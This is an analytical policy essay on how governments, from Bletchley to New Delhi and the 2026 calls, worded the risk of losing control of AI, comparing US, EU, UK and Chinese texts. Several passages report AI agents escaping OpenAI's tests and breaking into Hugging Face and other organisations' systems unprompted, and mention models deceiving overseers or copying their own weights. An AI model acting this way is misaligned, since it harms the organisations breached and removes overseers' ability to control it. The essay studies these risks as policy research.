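Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), created a category called the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of what such a model might do: help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or act in ways "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

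"Permitting" could cover a model that deceives its own operators, or a company that uses a model to hide something from an inspector, which would be misuse. The reporting rules suggest that Biden's officials were thinking at least partly of the model itself. Developers had to give the government the results of their safety tests. Until official guidance on testing existed, these had to include results from tests for "self-replication or propagation", if the developer had run any.

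The order covers only what a model can do, while the Seoul ministers later also included what a model tends to do. A model belongs to the order's category even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments replaced a clause about AI systems reducing human control with the vaguer "issues of control". The United States accepted this wording in the same week that it put "evasion of human control" into a domestic order with legal force. The change is therefore unlikely to have been made because the US government thought the risk was imaginary, whoever asked for it.

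### What replaced it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), federal policy has since moved from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, towards AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is mostly about building faster and exporting more. It also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes the model hard to predict and so hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan presents this unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI more widely, and proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency. In technical work, "AI control" usually means keeping a model safe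 even if it is misaligned. The plan does not say that people might lose control, so it counts, barely, as "principle only".

The executive order of 2 June 2026 responded to models that are very good at hacking. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials design a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Sharing access is voluntary, and the order rules out using this arrangement to create a licensing requirement.

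A model that was excellent at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would therefore not be covered, though it would have been under the 2023 order, which required only one of the two abilities. In practice, a model with one ability may also have the other, since the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests that summer were training on cybersecurity tasks, but the later order gives officials no reason to look for deception.

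The order's section on crime has the same gap. It directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who use AI agents to steal data. Both cases involve a person using AI as a tool for a criminal purpose. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so it is hard to say who "utilized" them for the crime. Trump signed the order before the companies disclosed that incident and has not issued a replacement that addresses it.

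### What the Pentagon means by "controllable"

Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) focuses more on control than the order does. It requires all AI that these bodies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines "steerable" and "controllable".

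Steerability is the ability to influence a system's internal workings so that it pursues chosen goals. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Together they mean nearly the same thing as the UN panel's "direct, constrain or stop". A general whose AI system had neither property would have lost control of it in the panel's sense.

The memorandum still counts as "principle only", because it requires these properties without saying that a system might lack them. It does tell agencies to prioritise research into both, which implies that the problem is unsolved. Its definition of an AI incident covers lost data and "performance degradation", including technical malfunctions and attacks by adversaries, but would not clearly cover an agent that performs well while working against its operators.

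Much of the memorandum concerns outside interference with AI systems rather than loss of control over the AI itself. It requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Arthur Mensch raised a similar concern about suppliers in New Delhi, that a foreign company might turn off a hospital's AI. The requirement can also make it harder to keep control of the AI itself. If a model in military use began to misbehave, its developer might be the first to notice and the best placed to stop it, but the memorandum limits what the developer could do without permission.

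Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June texts as the start of a more cautious approach after a period in which companies faced fairly few restrictions. The administration has become more cautious about attackers using models for cyberattacks, and even required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Apart from the memorandum's demand for controllable systems, however, this caution has not extended to what a model might do by itself.

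### What the European code obliges companies to do

A recital in the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control" and then mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals explain the law but have no legal force of their own. The Act's articles require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023.

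The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how a developer can meet these duties. Every signatory must assess such a model for four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code lists possible causes of a loss of control, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Most of these also appear in the red lines that the IDAIS scientists drew in Beijing.

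Under the code, a company that wants to release a new model in Europe must first work out how the model might cause a loss of control, test it for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate the risk. It compares the result with risk levels it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the release back. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report with its evidence. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that it could not find anyone qualified.

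The duties continue after release. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the code includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. It has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The Paris Call's signatories, by contrast, only saw value in better reporting of such events.

Like the Seoul commitments, the code is weakened by letting each company set its own risk levels. It is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and no other text in the table above sets a penalty for ignoring loss of control.

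The EU is therefore the clearest case of a government that names the risk in its own laws and policies but not in joint texts. It endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025 while experts were drafting the code, and early drafts already listed loss of control. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months after publishing the final version. It evidently took the risk seriously both times, but there is no sign that it asked for a sentence on the subject in Paris or New Delhi. It may have argued for one and lost, or it may have decided not to press the point because it already had a law.

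### Two institutes change their names

Britain has no general law on AI, so the best evidence of its government's views is the work it pays for. In November 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

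The institute dropped bias but kept working on loss of control, although the examples in its announcement were all of misuse. Two months after the announcement, it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 has a section on loss of control. The best models succeeded at 60% of the institute's self-replication tasks in 2025, up from 5% in 2023, though in simplified settings.

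Two months after that report, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention loss of control, a risk that Britain's own institute had been measuring.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude loss of control, for which the evidence in mid-2025 came almost entirely from laboratory experiments. It is also nearly the opposite of "speculative", the word the head of the American delegation used in New Delhi for the risks he wanted governments to ignore.

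Still, the Action Plan gave the renamed centre a role in the Pentagon's research on AI control a month later. Some of the safety work seems to have continued without being labelled as safety.

### China's three texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. In the official English translation, it calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The initiative warns about misuse by terrorists and criminal groups but not about loss of control, so it counts as "principle only". At Bletchley, China endorsed a text that was more explicit about loss of control than its own initiative.

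The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, has 13 points. Most are about access, including computing power, data, open-source models and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. The plan's principles include 安全可控, "safe and controllable". Chinese officials have long used 可控, "controllable", to describe technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, a concern similar to the one about contractors in the American memorandum. It is therefore unclear from the phrase alone whether it refers to the risk of losing control of AI or of depending on foreign companies.

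The third text, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, refers unambiguously to losing control of AI. A national standards committee published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. One of its principles is 可信应用、防范失控, roughly "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". 失控 is the ordinary Chinese term for losing control, and the IDAIS scientists use it too. The framework says people must prevent losses of control that would threaten humanity's survival and development. The first version, published a year earlier, warned that a future AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. This warning is similar to the clause governments removed from the Bletchley draft, but more vivid.

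The framework is not law, and a standards committee does not speak for the foreign ministry, but the regulator's involvement suggests that it reflects more than the views of a few engineers. The framework sorts risks into those inside the technology, those from its use and those that follow from its use. China's ambassador seems to have drawn on this scheme when he told the Security Council about "endogenous and derivative" risks, but he did not mention that it includes loss of control.

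China thus describes the risk most plainly in a technical document for its own industry and most mildly in texts addressed to other countries. This may be because the initiative and the action plan were partly meant to win support from developing countries, which China expected to care more about access to AI than about losing control of it. It could also be because a government has little to gain from telling foreign customers that its AI might become uncontrollable. China's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration five months after the framework is consistent with either explanation, but not with China disbelieving in the risk.

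### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China have also issued joint statements, without the dozens of other governments whose involvement weakens summit texts. Most of these statements concern weapons or misuse, so headlines about "human control" can easily give the false impression that they address the risk of losing control of AI.

| Date | What the two governments said | Which risk it covers |
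|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Delegating a military decision |
| May 2026 | They will hold a dialogue on AI | None specified |
| September 2026 | The dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and a channel will handle incidents | None specified, though a loss of control could qualify |
| November 2026, Chinese account | AI should always remain under human control | AI in general, as a principle |
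| November 2026, American account | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | Delegating a military decision |

Biden and Xi made the first of these statements in Lima on 16 November 2024. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* describes it as an agreement that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The promise covers only what each government does with its own machines, so either side could keep it and still have an AI system escape from a company's data centre. It would help with loss of control only by limiting the damage an unreliable system could do.

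Little followed for a year and a half. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that China and the United States last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. She finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more specific, saying that a protocol would "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to The Standard. His concern is misuse, which is a natural place for two rivals to begin because neither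 wants criminals to have the same tools as its own hackers.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi visited Washington in September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. This is the most direct evidence that disbelief in the risk, and not only dislike of international bodies, keeps it out of American texts.

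The two governments nevertheless agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly identical. The American version announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI" in both places. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title does not mean the talks are about machines that could outthink people. The White House told reporters that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement does not use it.

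Neither version defines "incident". The channel could be more useful against loss of control than anything else the two governments have agreed on. Suppose an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might reasonably take this for an attack by the US government. A phone call would let US officials explain what had happened and help stop the model. But the channel would be just as useful for dealing with a criminal's cyberattack, and the governments did not say which they had in mind.

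Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their accounts of the meeting have little in common. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate "to guard against safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This repeats the wording of his 2023 initiative and refers to AI in general. The Chinese account does not mention an agreement on military AI.

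Bessent described such an agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, on "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower, because an AI system that picks targets for a single drone makes a military decision but hardly takes a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who only receives a copy of the order is involved. China may well have agreed to something like this and left it out of its summary, but Bessent's remarks are the only account of the agreement until the two governments publish a text.

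Trump gave a third account, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation the same day. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

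## Why states and scientists used different words

Governments have mentioned the risk of losing control of AI only in texts with 30 or fewer endorsers. Scientists have nearly always named it, whether a text had 20 signatories or 100 contributors. The main reason is probably that a summit host has to satisfy every government whose endorsement it wants, while scientists need no government's approval. But this difference in procedure can't explain the whole record, because some small groups of governments also left the risk out, and the United States and China both accepted the Bletchley wording.

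The first table covers the 11 texts that governments endorsed or adopted. For a UN text, "in" means only that the country let it pass without a vote.

| Text | Type | Endorsers | US | China | Reading | Strongest hedge on the risk | Main action on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Summit | 28 countries and the EU, later 29 | In | In | Described | "may arise from potential" | Research and cooperation |
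| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | UN | No vote | In | In | Principle only | Risk absent | Encourage testing |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Summit | 10 countries and the EU | In | Out | Silent | Risk absent | Link safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Summit | 27 countries and the EU | In | Out | Described | "could be posed by the potential" | Work on thresholds |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | UN | No vote | In | In | Silent | Risk absent | None specific to control |
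| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN | Consensus | In | In | Principle only | Risk absent | Promote human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Summit | About 60 countries | Out | In | Silent | Risk absent | Note earlier promises |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | UN | No vote | In | In | Principle only | Risk absent | Set up a panel and a dialogue |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Summit | 89 countries, 2 organisations | In | In | Silent | Risk absent | Note a voluntary set of tools |
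| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders' appeal | 20 countries and the Commission president | Out | Out | Described | "scientists and executives are warning" | Ask for mandatory testing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Leaders and companies | 9 governments, about 10 companies | Out | Out | Named | None | Build shutdown mechanisms |

No government had to endorse the texts in the second table.

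| Text | Type | People or companies behind it | Reading | Strongest hedge on the risk | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five IDAIS statements, 2023 to 2026 | Open statements | 19 to 32 signatories in the first four | Named | "may escape" | Red lines and outside audits |
| UN advisory body, December 2023 | Expert report | 39 members | Named | People disagree on how to assess it | Monitoring and emergency response |
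| Companies' Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Company pledge | 16 companies, later 20 | Silent | Risk absent | Stop if a risk is intolerable |
| International AI Safety Report, three editions, 2024 to 2026 | Consensus report | 75 to more than 100 experts | Named | Opinion "varies greatly" | None allowed |
| UN advisory body, September 2024 | Expert report | The advisory body | Named, barely | Only a future "prospect" | Perhaps reconsider an agency |
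| Singapore Consensus, two editions, 2025 and 2026 | Research agenda | More than 100 participants in 2025 | Named | Assessment is mostly prediction | Research priorities |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Open statement | More than 300 signatories | Described | "many experts" warn | Red lines by the end of 2026 |
| UN scientific panel, July and September 2026 | Consensus reports | 40 members | Named | No estimate of probability | None allowed |

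Published comparisons focus mostly on the summits. *AI summitry growth beats safety*, from CEPA, a think tank on European policy, compares Bletchley with New Delhi and describes a gradual shift from safety to growth. eTrade for all finds the Paris statement more modest than its "ambitious" predecessors, but welcomes the move away from Bletchley's focus on risk. Both are right about the summits as a whole, but the shift was neither steady nor permanent. The Seoul ministers were more explicit about control than the Bletchley governments had been, and some governments returned to the subject in September 2026.

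### Whether large groups drop contested words

Every text with more than 30 endorsers leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, and the summits grew just as that risk disappeared from their declarations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) counts 28 participants at each of the first two summits and more than 90 countries expected at the third. RUSI noted that France presented the third summit as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences. CEPA thinks the New Delhi Declaration attracted so many endorsers "by design", because it creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

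However, a large group can also keep a contested idea by making it vague. Dražen Pehar explains in *Use of Ambiguities in Peace Agreements* (2001) that when neither side will concede and time is short, negotiators can simulate a compromise with wording that each side interprets in its own way. For example, UN Security Council resolution 242 of 1967 called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could argue that it meant some of the territories, while Arab states could argue that it meant all of them.

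The Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is ambiguous in the same useful way, because a government worried about runaway machines could sign it alongside one thinking of faulty software. The United States, China and India had already accepted the phrase, so the drafters in Paris and New Delhi could have reused it. The number of governments that had to agree therefore explains the softer wording at Bletchley better than it explains why later summits dropped the subject.

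The G7's language on AI safety changed between 2023 and 2025 while its seven member countries stayed the same, so group size cannot explain the change. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) compares the group's texts over several years. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers covered tests for the risk of "self-replicating" models, but its leaders' June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety".

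The two Seoul texts are an even closer comparison. On 21 May 2024, ten governments and the EU endorsed a declaration that did not mention control. The next day, the same ten and the EU joined 17 others in describing AI systems that evade human oversight. The larger group was more explicit, probably because leaders were setting out general aims while their ministers filled in the details. Some omissions may reflect only how officials divided the work between documents.

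### What the host decides

Each summit's text reflects its host's interests. Britain wanted a summit about frontier risks, while India wanted one about development. France's plans for 2025 also leaned towards access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three initiatives that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, wanted to launch at the summit: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing.

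Bouverot's proposal for a new organisation is surprising, because she had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction. It suggests that she objected to a particular fear more than to international rules. France also endorsed stronger language in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, where it and Britain looked forward to the summit and declared that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

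France then hosted the Paris Call in November 2026, under the same president, so the host country alone can't determine the wording. But the 2025 summit had participants from more than 100 countries, while about 50 people discussed the Paris Call. A host may have the most influence when it chooses the attendees and the topic, because those choices affect which objections the drafters will face.

### The change of government in Washington

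Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has not endorsed an international declaration that names or describes loss of control. Kraus considers his administration a major cause of the wider move away from safety, partly because governments trying to ease tensions with the United States may avoid policies the administration dislikes.

Kraus also notes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The term does sometimes cover misinformation, diversity and climate change, all of which appear in the G7's code of conduct. The administration therefore had a reason to oppose the word "safety" that was unrelated to losing control of AI. A host that removed the word for that reason could lose a passage on control along with it. This might help explain how the "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" before the New Delhi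 summit.

The timing does not fit perfectly. Kraus notes that France began planning its summit well before Trump's election, and that in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI. Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed that the rules cover such models. In between, investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a new French AI company. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral". This is good evidence that commercial ambition was moving France away from regulation while Biden was still president, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to remove a sentence on control.

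The 2025 Paris statement did not mention the risk of losing control of AI, even though the United States refused to sign it. This also counts against the explanation, but only weakly, because the drafters may still have hoped for an American signature when they settled the wording.

The next table counts the government texts that name or describe the risk.

| Position of the country | Texts | Named or described |
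|---|---|---|
| United States in, under Biden | 6 | 2 |
| United States in, under Trump | 2 | 0 |
| United States out | 3 | 2 |
| China in | 7 | 1 |
| China out | 4 | 3 |

The Biden administration had accepted four texts that omitted the risk of losing control, including one it had drafted. Explicit wording is also more common in texts China did not join than in texts the United States did not join. But China accepted the Bletchley wording and names loss of control in its own safety framework, so this pattern does not show that China keeps the risk out. The pattern may instead reflect group size, because China belongs to the universal UN bodies and joined the largest summit declarations, while the more explicit texts came from smaller groups.

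### Access and the poorer countries

Another common explanation is that poorer countries care more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it. The New Delhi Declaration and the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building are both consistent with this. GDN Online reported that the New Delhi text stressed that AI resources should not remain concentrated in a few advanced economies.

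Several poorer countries have nevertheless endorsed more explicit texts. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda accepted both the Bletchley wording and the Seoul ministers' passage on evading oversight. In 2026, Kenya and South Africa joined the Call for Control, and Government.nl lists Sierra Leone as a signatory of the Paris Call. These are only a few of the countries that want better access to AI, but they show that a government can want access and still sign a warning about control.

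Concern about access probably helped push loss of control down the agenda, but rich countries can also put access and growth first. The Seoul Declaration did not mention loss of control, and almost all its endorsers were wealthy. The G7 countries are also wealthy, and their leaders omitted the word "safety" in 2025. Kraus suggests that some democracies feared falling even further behind the United States and China, which together had about 90% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

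The Call for Control also shows that drafters can include both subjects. Its clause on access took very little away from the rest of the text and gave poorer governments a reason to sign.

### Uncertain evidence and the climate comparison

Weak evidence is probably not why governments avoided mentioning the risk. In 2023 there was little more than theory and early experiments, and experts disagreed widely, but governments could hedge their wording, as they did at Bletchley and Seoul, instead of omitting the risk. The evidence had grown by the time of the Paris and New Delhi summits, each held only a few weeks after a new edition of the International AI Safety Report. If evidence had determined the wording, those declarations should have been more explicit than the Seoul statement.

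Scientists also wrote differently depending on the kind of text. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 sounds far more urgent than the Safety Report that followed seven months later, although their findings are compatible. Bengio helped lead both, so a difference in belief probably does not explain the contrast. A consensus report, unlike an open statement, has to represent people who disagree.

Even open statements rely on other people's authority. The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* attributed their warning about human control to "many experts", a group that overlapped with the signatories themselves, who included ten Nobel laureates, as Transformer reported, and many AI researchers. A year later, the leaders behind the Call for Control also relied on the authority of others. The difference in wording is therefore only partly between scientists and states, because consensus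 reports and open appeals also differ.

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, scientists write a long report, and delegates from nearly 200 governments then review and approve its summary line by line. The scientists check that the changes stay consistent with the science. Oil-exporting countries take part, and the summaries still contain findings that are inconvenient for them, so government approval does not always remove such findings.

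Governments have softened the wording of some climate findings rather than remove them. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued over how to describe humanity's influence on the climate, and changed "appreciable" to "discernible". In 2021, governments approved a summary that said it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. The wording grew stronger as the evidence did, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to the AI declarations between Seoul and New Delhi.

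The crucial difference may be that IPCC delegates have to start from a scientific report, and a government that wants to delete a finding must explain why to the people who wrote it. In New Delhi, governments published a declaration 18 days after the second Safety Report, and nobody had to reconcile the two. Governments might have found it harder to leave out the risk of losing control if they had been required to summarise that report, even in wording they approved themselves.

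Government approval also has drawbacks. *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) describes a dispute over an IPCC summary in which governments rejected figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Such figures could imply which countries should do more. The data stayed in the full report, but many officials read only the summary. A similar process for AI might remove anything that implicated particular countries or companies. It would also be slow, and evidence about AI agents can become outdated within months.

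The IPCC's hedges are also more informative. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while the AI Safety Report uses "some experts" without a defined scale.

### The incidents of 2026

Between the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 and September 2026, governments adopted five texts in the first table, and none of them names or describes the risk of losing control of AI. After AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems, two groups of governments named or described it within two months. The leaders behind the Call for Control, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, were clearly responding to events, as they wrote that they had "seen" AI systems get past their testing safeguards.

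Some of the same governments changed their wording within months. According to Brookings, every G7 country endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February. By 10 November, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan had signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Their national interests can't have changed much in nine months. They had a new reason to be explicit after the incidents, and they could sign the two calls without American agreement.

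This is the best evidence that incidents mattered, but they didn't persuade everyone. Most countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration were not on the published lists for either call. The United States still rejected global governance, and its agreement with China on handling AI incidents does not specifically mention loss of control. Explicit wording also didn't require incidents, because the Seoul ministers had described the risk two years earlier.

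### Pressure to act and the choice of duties

A government that calls something a serious risk can expect to be asked what it will do about it. Research on soft law (international commitments weaker than a binding treaty) helps explain why this matters even in a declaration. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) write that states can soften an agreement by making it less binding, making it less precise, or giving nobody else the power to interpret and enforce it. They argue that softer agreements take less effort to negotiate, require states to give up less sovereignty and are easier to adapt when the future is uncertain.

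*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the companies' commitments and the 2025 Paris statement as "voluntary outcomes". None of them is binding or has an enforcer, so in theory governments could have agreed to precise wording without accepting any legal duty. They were often vague anyway, which suggests that they expected the words themselves to have consequences.

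States had some reason to expect that naming the risk would bring pressure to act on it. Critics used the Bletchley sentence to attack the draft statement for Paris, and the UN advisory body cited the prospect of uncontrollable AI as a reason to reconsider an international agency. But the pressure has been fairly weak. The Seoul ministers described the risk and planned to identify thresholds, yet they had agreed on none by the next summit and faced no obvious consequences. Companies have also promised to act without naming the risk. Their Seoul commitments, in the AGORA copy, include a promise to stop but do not mention control.

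Diplomats also need someone to assign a duty to. States can promise to supervise AI and companies can promise to test it, but an AI system can't make such a commitment, so it is natural for diplomats to turn "AI may escape control" into "humans should oversee AI". All three texts that contain only the oversight principle come from the UN General Assembly, whose members are states and whose resolutions are mostly addressed to them.

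Governments' habit of assigning duties explains why they demand human oversight, but not why they omit the danger. UN resolutions usually begin with a preamble, where governments can express concern about a problem before they ask anyone to act. The Seoul ministers wrote about a model's "propensity to evade human oversight" and then about the responsibility of developers. The leaders behind the Call for Control likewise described what AI systems had done before saying what companies should do.

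The dispute over the IPCC's figures suggests a narrower version of this explanation. Governments may find it fairly easy to agree on a declaration that names a danger without holding anyone in particular responsible, and much harder when the wording implies who is at fault. The Call for Control fits this version, since its signatories described the incidents without naming OpenAI. So does the Paris Call, whose signatories want the law to clarify responsibility but do not assign any themselves.

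### How far 11 texts can separate the causes

Eleven texts are too few to test eight explanations properly, especially when several changes happened together. The summits became much larger in February 2025, just after Trump returned to office and while governments were competing for AI investment. In autumn 2026, the incidents, the smaller groups and the absence of the United States and China also coincided. The texts are not independent either, because many of the same officials reuse wording they have already cleared.

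The close comparisons deserve more weight than the totals. The Seoul texts show that a larger group can be more explicit when the hosts, the date and the American government stay the same. The G7 shows that a group can shift its focus away from risk without adding members. The five G7 governments that changed their wording in 2026 show how much new events can matter once a text no longer needs American support. The need for a common text and Washington's opposition best explain the outcome in New Delhi, though the host's preferences and the demand for access probably made the subject easier to drop. The incidents best explain the return of explicit wording.

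That judgement is tentative because the negotiations were mostly secret. The published drafts rarely show who asked for a change, and the earliest ones for Paris and New Delhi already omit the risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government vetoed a sentence about it or the hosts never proposed one. A record of which delegation removed a sentence would be more useful here than more final texts.

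Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, as CEPA notes, and its outcome will help test these explanations. If the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorse a sentence on loss of control there, the events of 2026 mattered more than the size of the group. If the text omits the risk again, that would favour the explanations based on size and on American opposition, though it wouldn't distinguish between them.

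### Whether the words changed later commitments

Later documents reused Bletchley's wording. The EU's AI Act repeated the phrase "unintended issues of control", and the second Safety Report cited it to justify its focus. The EU's code of practice later required signatories to assess the risk of losing control. EU officials had wanted to discuss losing control of AI before Bletchley, so the declaration should not be credited with the code. But it gave later drafters wording that many governments had already accepted.

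The Seoul ministers' more explicit wording had less effect than the companies' commitments, because the commitments gave each company a deadline that a watchdog could check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treated shared thresholds as an agreed next step for the summits, but governments never took that step. The Paris Call's signatories credited the companies' commitments and left out the ministers' statement.

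This suggests that naming an actor and a deadline does more to prompt later action than using the phrase "loss of control", though it doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last. Kraus gives the example of the AI Elections Accord, in which companies promised in 2024 to limit AI's risks to elections. Many published progress reports, but the pledge expired at the end of that year and there was no effort to replace it at the next Munich Security Conference.

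Better records would make such comparisons easier. Partnership on AI promised in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track what governments and companies agreed at each summit and how much of it they have carried out. Tracking will work better for the commitments companies made in Seoul than for the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments agreed to so little that it would be hard to show that one had failed to do it.
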